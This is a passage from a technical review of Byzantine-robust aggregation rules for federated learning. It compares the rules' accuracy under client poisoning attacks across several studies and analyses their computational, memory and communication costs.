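The study by Li, Ngai and Voigt compared eight rules under identical conditions, with 20 clients, five of them Byzantine. Its models are small by today's standards, but it remains a useful early record of how much uneven data matter. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies for a small transformer network with 50 local steps per round. "Lowest" is the lowest result across six attack settings:

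| Rule | Even data, no attack | Even data, lowest | Uneven data, no attack | Uneven data, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.2% | 10.0% | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 54.5% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| Geometric median | 72.9% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.7% | 65.0% | 57.6% | 17.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8% | 61.1% | 63.0% | 18.6% |
| Clipped clustering | 79.7% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 24.3% |

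With 25% Byzantine clients, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all remained useful when data was distributed evenly across clients, but no rule did when it was distributed unevenly. On uneven data, Krum and the geometric median were less than half as accurate as the plain mean even without an attack. On even data, the most damaging attack on Krum was to send the mean multiplied by −0.5, which reduced the plain mean's accuracy by only four points.

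The trimmed mean's results without an attack may be too favourable. On MNIST they match the mean's to two decimal places in all four tests, so the server probably trimmed nothing when there were no attackers. Clipped clustering, which the study proposes, shortens long updates, groups them by direction and averages the largest group. Li, Ngai and Voigt conclude that it handles most attacks when the data are evenly distributed, although its lowest result in that setting is slightly below the median's.

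### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Tripathi and colleagues used 100 clients with very uneven CIFAR-10 data. Ten clients took part in each round, two of them Byzantine, and the model was a small convolutional network. The figures are averages over all training rounds, so they also penalise slow learning:

| Rule | No attack | Lowest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 39.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 45.2% |
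| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 47.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 35.7% |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 39.0% |
| Bulyan | 39.0% | 33.8% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% |

Krum performed almost equally badly with and without attackers, so its low accuracy comes mainly from the uneven data. Multi-Krum did far better overall and lost little accuracy under attack. The comparison is unfair to Bulyan, whose guarantee requires 11 clients for two attackers. The attack that most damaged the geometric median imitates the directions in which the model moved in earlier rounds. Tripathi and colleagues designed it to evade defences like their own SpectralKrum.

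Wang and colleagues tested a rule of their own based on a *truncated quadratic* loss. The server starts from an estimate of the honest mean and repeatedly moves it toward the clients' vectors, ignoring any vector beyond a threshold distance. A distant vector therefore has no influence, whereas in the geometric median it still pulls with a force of 1. All clients used momentum. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy under six attacks, with half of the MNIST images and 40% of the CIFAR-10 images sorted by label. RFA is Pillutla and colleagues' version of the geometric median, and Krum is the changed version that works for any f below n/2:

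| Rule | MNIST, 5 of 20 Byzantine | MNIST, 7 of 20 | CIFAR-10, 2 of 25 | CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.6% | 65.0% | 35.1% | 39.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.1% | 57.8% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 87.9% | 31.7% | 56.0% | 46.8% |
| RFA | 21.6% | 9.5% | 58.8% | 53.3% |
| Truncated quadratic | 95.0% | 91.5% | 67.4% | 68.2% |

For a few of these entries, the paper's stated "worst case" is higher than its lowest result, so the table uses the lowest result. Krum's apparent improvement from five to seven attackers on MNIST is probably due to chance. The 65.0% result has a standard deviation of 48 points, so some runs must have succeeded while others failed completely.

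The choice of attacks partly explains the truncated quadratic rule's large lead. For the reversed mean, Wang and colleagues chose a factor of −3(n − f)/f, which is −9 for five attackers among 20, to make the hostile vectors longer than the honest ones. A rule that ignores distant vectors handles such attacks well. They left out the small reversed mean that hurt Krum most on even data in 2023. They did include the small-shift attack, which caused the new rule's lowest results on MNIST.

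The older rules rank differently across these tests. The geometric median (GeoMed) was the best rule without an attack in Tripathi and colleagues' test and the best of the four older rules with four attackers on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy collapsed on MNIST. All these networks have non-convex losses, so Dong and colleagues' "convex" label for GeoMed does not predict where it fails. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which have proofs for non-convex losses, also dropped below 60% accuracy with seven attackers on MNIST.

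None of the three recent comparisons includes Byzantine SGD, RSA or DRACO, so GeoMed is the only one of the three methods labelled "convex" that they test. Only the comparison by Tripathi and colleagues includes Bulyan. Li, Ngai and Voigt excluded methods like DRACO because the extra computation grows with the number of attackers.

Most of the comparisons also come from researchers who are proposing a new defence and who choose the attacks, the data split and the settings of the competing rules. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, for example, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) propose a server that learns a weight for each client along with the model and can set the weights of suspicious clients to zero. They report that it consistently outperforms existing methods, including in a test with 200 clients, 40% of them Byzantine. Unusually, Tripathi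 and colleagues report that their own defence, SpectralKrum, came only fifth of nine on average. Neither Malkani nor Chen, Zhang and Huang proposed a new rule, but Malkani used only linear models, and Chen, Zhang and Huang tested only the trimmed mean, against random noise.

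## What the methods cost to run

Accuracy under attack is only part of a comparison, because the methods also differ in cost. A training run has four costs, and the complexity ratings of Dong and colleagues cover only the first:

- the server's computation in each round
- the clients' computation in each round
- the data that clients and server send each other
- the number of rounds, which multiplies the other three

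### Counting the server's operations

We count each addition, multiplication or comparison of two numbers as one operation. The server receives n vectors of d numbers per round, so even the mean takes nd operations.

RSA needs about twice as many operations, because the server compares each number it receives with its own value to get a sign, then adds the sign to a total.

For the median, the server can sort the n values of each parameter, which takes about $n\log_2n$ comparisons, or $dn\log_2n$ for a model with d parameters. The trimmed mean needs the same sort and a sum. Some algorithms find the median without a full sort, in a number of steps proportional to n. Zuo and colleagues therefore list both rules at order nd in their Fed-NGA paper.

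Krum needs the distance between every pair of vectors. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each squared distance takes d subtractions, d multiplications and d additions, so the total is

$$\frac32\,n(n-1)\,d$$

Ranking each client's neighbours adds order $n^2\log n$ operations, so Alistarh and colleagues give Krum's running time as order $n^2(d+\log n)$. The $\log n$ term makes no practical difference when the model has millions of parameters.

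Bulyan runs Krum n − 2f times, which would take order n³d operations if the server recalculated the distances every time. Damaskinos and colleagues calculate the distances once and update only the scores after each selection. This reduces the total to order n²d, including the sorting in Bulyan's second stage.

For GeoMed, one step of Weiszfeld's iteration takes 3nd operations for the distances and 2nd for the weighted average. If the server first averages the clients' vectors in k batches, each step takes 5kd operations instead of 5nd, and the batching takes nd additions once at the start.

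Byzantine SGD takes nd operations to update the running sums $B_i$ and 2nd to update $A_i$. The server then finds $B_{\rm med}$ and $g_{\rm med}$ by testing random candidates. Each test takes 3nd operations because it measures the distance from one candidate to all n vectors. On average, the server needs to test at most about n/(n − f) candidates. It can reuse the distances from the successful candidate to decide which clients to exclude. Averaging the accepted gradients takes up to nd more operations.

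DRACO's repetition code compares each vector with one candidate, which takes n·d operations. The cyclic code takes 2·n·d operations for the inner products and up to 4·n·d to combine the honest messages, because it uses complex numbers. Locating the Byzantine clients adds little, since it involves only n numbers.

### A case with 100 clients and ten million parameters

Suppose n = 100, f = 10 and d = 10 million. The figures below assume that the server sorts to find medians, computes Bulyan's distances once, and runs three Weiszfeld steps starting from the mean, with one client per batch. DRACO's repetition code uses four groups of 25 because 100 clients cannot be split evenly into groups of 21.

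| Method | Order | Operations per round |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (not robust) | nd | 1 × 10⁹ |
| DRACO, repetition code | nd | 1 × 10⁹ |
| RSA | nd | 2 × 10⁹ (10⁹ signs and 10⁹ additions) |
| DRACO, cyclic code | nd | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Coordinate-wise median | nd log n | 6.6 × 10⁹ |
| Trimmed mean | nd log n | 7.4 × 10⁹ |
| Byzantine SGD | nd | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| GeoMed | nd per step | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Krum | n²d | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
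| Bulyan | n²d | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |

Krum's figure comes from calculating distances for 4,950 pairs, at 30 million operations each. Bulyan's second stage adds about 4% to that. If the server recalculated the distances in each of Bulyan's 80 selection rounds, the total would be about 5 × 10¹² operations.

A server that performs 100 billion operations per second would take 1.5 seconds to run Krum and less than 0.2 seconds to run any method above it in the table.

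These counts don't include memory. With the mean or RSA, the server can add each message to a running total and then discard the message. For the median, Krum or GeoMed, it normally keeps all 100 vectors, which take 4 GB at four bytes per number. Byzantine SGD needs another 4 GB for the running sums $B_i$, which the server must keep between rounds.

### Published complexities that disagree

Dong and colleagues write that GeoMed's cost grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This is wrong. Chen and colleagues give a cost of order

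$$nd+fd\log^3N$$

for an approximate median that is accurate enough for their theorem, and both terms are proportional to d. The server only has to minimise a convex function, which standard methods do to any fixed accuracy without exponential cost. Dong and colleagues' own experiment also rules out exponential growth. They ran GeoMed for 5,000 rounds on a softmax model for MNIST, which has 7,840 weights. If the cost doubled with every weight, a single round would take a number of operations with more than 2,300 digits.

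The factor log³N comes from a 2016 algorithm by Cohen and colleagues that has a proven running time. Zuo and colleagues use this algorithm to assess the running time of methods based on the geometric median, because Weiszfeld's iteration does not always converge. With N = 60,000 examples, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations in the case above, ignoring constant factors. This is close to the number for Krum and about eight times the number for three Weiszfeld steps.

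Dong and colleagues rate GeoMed's computational load "high" and Krum's "medium", but this order depends on the number of clients. With ten clients, as in their test, three Weiszfeld steps for GeoMed take slightly more computation than Krum. With 100 clients, Krum takes as much computation as about 30 steps.

The abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper gives a formula for the server's total computation over all of training, but the derivation gives the same formula for a single round. The derivation is more reliable. Training takes on the order of log N rounds, so the total is larger than the abstract's figure by that factor.

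The two figures for RSA are even further apart. Li and colleagues claim that RSA takes about as much computation as ordinary SGD, while Zuo and colleagues list it at order $nd^{3.5}$ because, they say, the server must solve n convex problems. The exponent 3.5 probably comes from interior-point methods, general solvers that are usually estimated to take about √d steps of order d³ each. But RSA takes only one gradient step per round instead of solving its penalised problem, and that step requires only signs and additions, so order nd is correct.

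Li and colleagues' timing test supports this. RSA took only slightly longer than SGD in a run with 20 clients, 7,840 weights and 5,000 rounds. At $nd^{3.5}$ operations per round, that run would have needed about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 16 months at 100 billion operations per second.

Multi-Krum and Bulyan take on the order of n²d operations and averaging takes on the order of nd, so the ratio between them is of order n, however large d is. Damaskinos and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as needing essentially the same computation as averaging when d is much larger than n.

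### Why DRACO is "low" only at the server

The "low" rating for DRACO is correct for decoding, but the clients do most of its extra work. In a fully connected network, computing the gradient for one example takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work backwards from the error. With ten million parameters and 32 examples, one client needs about 1.9 × 10⁹ operations. To withstand ten Byzantine clients, DRACO's cyclic code requires every client to do this computation for 21 parts of the data instead of one.

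Across all 100 clients, DRACO's redundancy adds about 3.8 × 10¹² operations per round, roughly 26 times as many as Krum needs to compute its distances. The clients work in parallel, which shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the energy they use. DRACO requires the most total computation of the eight methods in this case.

### Client work and the number of rounds

The other methods add little to the clients' work in each round, but they differ in how many examples the clients process over a whole run. With a strongly convex loss, GeoMed needs only on the order of log N rounds, but the clients process all the data in each round. In Byzantine SGD, each client processes one example per round.

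Alistarh and colleagues compare the total number of single-example gradients that their Byzantine SGD and the coordinate-wise median need. In the earlier example, with a convex loss, 7,840 parameters, ten Byzantine clients among 100 and a target error of 0.01, their formulas give about 30,000 for Byzantine SGD and 7.8 billion for the median. Much of the gap comes from a factor of d, the number of parameters, in the median's proof. Without that factor, the median would still need about two million, because its clients go through all their data in each of about 100 rounds.

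Clients using the median don't have to process all their data every round, but very small mini-batches can reduce accuracy. When Damaskinos and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 250 images, the median needed no more rounds than the mean. With mini-batches of 20, it never reached the mean's accuracy.

### Communication

In most of the methods, as in ordinary training, the server sends each client one model per round and each client sends one vector back. With ten million parameters, that is 40 MB in each direction. RFA needs three exchanges per round instead of one. In the version of RSA where clients send only signs, each parameter takes one bit, which reduces each client's message from 40 MB to 1.25 MB. DRACO also needs an initial transfer of the shared data.

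A robust rule can shorten training when the network loses packets. Damaskinos and colleagues let eight of 19 clients send their gradients over UDP, a protocol that does not resend lost packets, and treated the damaged vectors as Byzantine. At 10% packet loss, this setup reached 30% accuracy more than six times faster than standard TensorFlow with a reliable protocol. But Multi-Krum can tolerate at most eight Byzantine clients among 19, so this setup could not also tolerate attackers among the other 11.

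### Measured aggregation times

Damaskinos and colleagues built AggregaThor on TensorFlow in 2019 and measured how long training took, without any attack, to reach half of the final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network had 1.75 million parameters, and the 19 clients and the server ran on CPUs in one cluster. Standard TensorFlow took 3 minutes 9 seconds. Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer. AggregaThor with a plain mean was already 7% slower than TensorFlow, and compared with that, Multi-Krum was about 11% slower and Bulyan about 34% slower.

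Aggregation took 27% of the running time for Multi-Krum, 35% for the median and 52% for Bulyan. If the rest of each round took equally long, the median took about one and a half times as long to aggregate as Multi-Krum, even though with 19 clients, computing Krum's distances takes about six times as many operations as sorting. This is probably because processors handle long runs of identical arithmetic very efficiently, while sorting involves many unpredictable comparisons. Bulyan both computes distances and sorts, and its aggregation took slightly longer than Multi-Krum's and the median's combined. Operation counts are therefore useful for estimating how running time grows, but unreliable for predicting which of two methods will run faster.

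Attackers' limited computing power is not a good reason to leave out Bulyan's second stage. Damaskinos and colleagues suggest using Multi-Krum without Bulyan if attackers have no more computing power than the server, and estimate that finding a harmful vector that Multi-Krum accepts would take about 10²⁰ operations per round with 100 clients and a billion parameters. But the attack on a single coordinate only requires averaging the honest vectors, which takes about 10¹¹ additions.

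For an iterative rule, the running time can also depend on what the attackers send. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the geometric median with 45 clients, five of them Byzantine:

| Network | Reversed gradients | Constant vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 161 s | 212 s |
| VGG-19 | 39 s | 75 s |
| AlexNet | 163 s | 275 s |

DRACO's decoding times barely changed between the two attacks. The geometric median solver probably needed more steps for some sets of vectors than for others. Running a fixed number of Weiszfeld steps would prevent attackers from slowing the server down this way, though the result might be less accurate.

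Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*, found much lower overheads in a simulation with ten clients and small convolutional networks. The median is the only one of the eight methods they tested. These are the ranges over three image datasets, with even and uneven data, presumably in seconds per round:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
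| Aggregation | 0.008–0.017 | 0.015–0.025 |
| Client training | 3.0–3.9 | 2.8–4.0 |
| Communication | 0.006–0.007 | 0.005–0.007 |

In Makris and colleagues' experiments, aggregation with the median took less than 1% of each round, compared with 35% in AggregaThor. One likely reason is that their clients trained models locally between aggregations, while AggregaThor's clients computed one mini-batch gradient at a time. When they doubled the number of clients to 20, the median's aggregation time on MNIST roughly doubled, as expected from the operation count. The communication times were simulated, so they don't show how long communication would take on a real mobile network.

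### When aggregation becomes the bottleneck

The server takes up a smaller share of each round's time when clients do more work per parameter. Larger mini-batches and more local steps lengthen client training without changing aggregation time. Convolutional networks also require more work per parameter, because they use each weight many times per image. Damaskinos and colleagues found that Multi-Krum and Bulyan scaled better on ResNet-50, whose gradients take much longer to compute, than on their small network.

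Communication often takes longer than either. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' tests on Amazon's cloud, communication took 94–98% of the time in each round for all three large networks when the server used a plain mean. A phone that uploads at 10 megabits per second needs 32 seconds to send ten million parameters, so the 1.5 seconds that Krum takes in the case above would add little to the round.

In a data centre, whether Krum becomes the bottleneck depends on the number of clients. A server that receives data at 10 gigabits per second and performs 100 billion operations per second can do 320 operations in the time it takes to receive one parameter. Krum needs about 1.5n operations per parameter received, where n is the number of clients per round, so it takes longer than the transfer when n exceeds about 210. With 1,000 clients, receiving the vectors takes 32 seconds and computing Krum's distances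 takes 150 seconds, while three Weiszfeld steps take less than two seconds.
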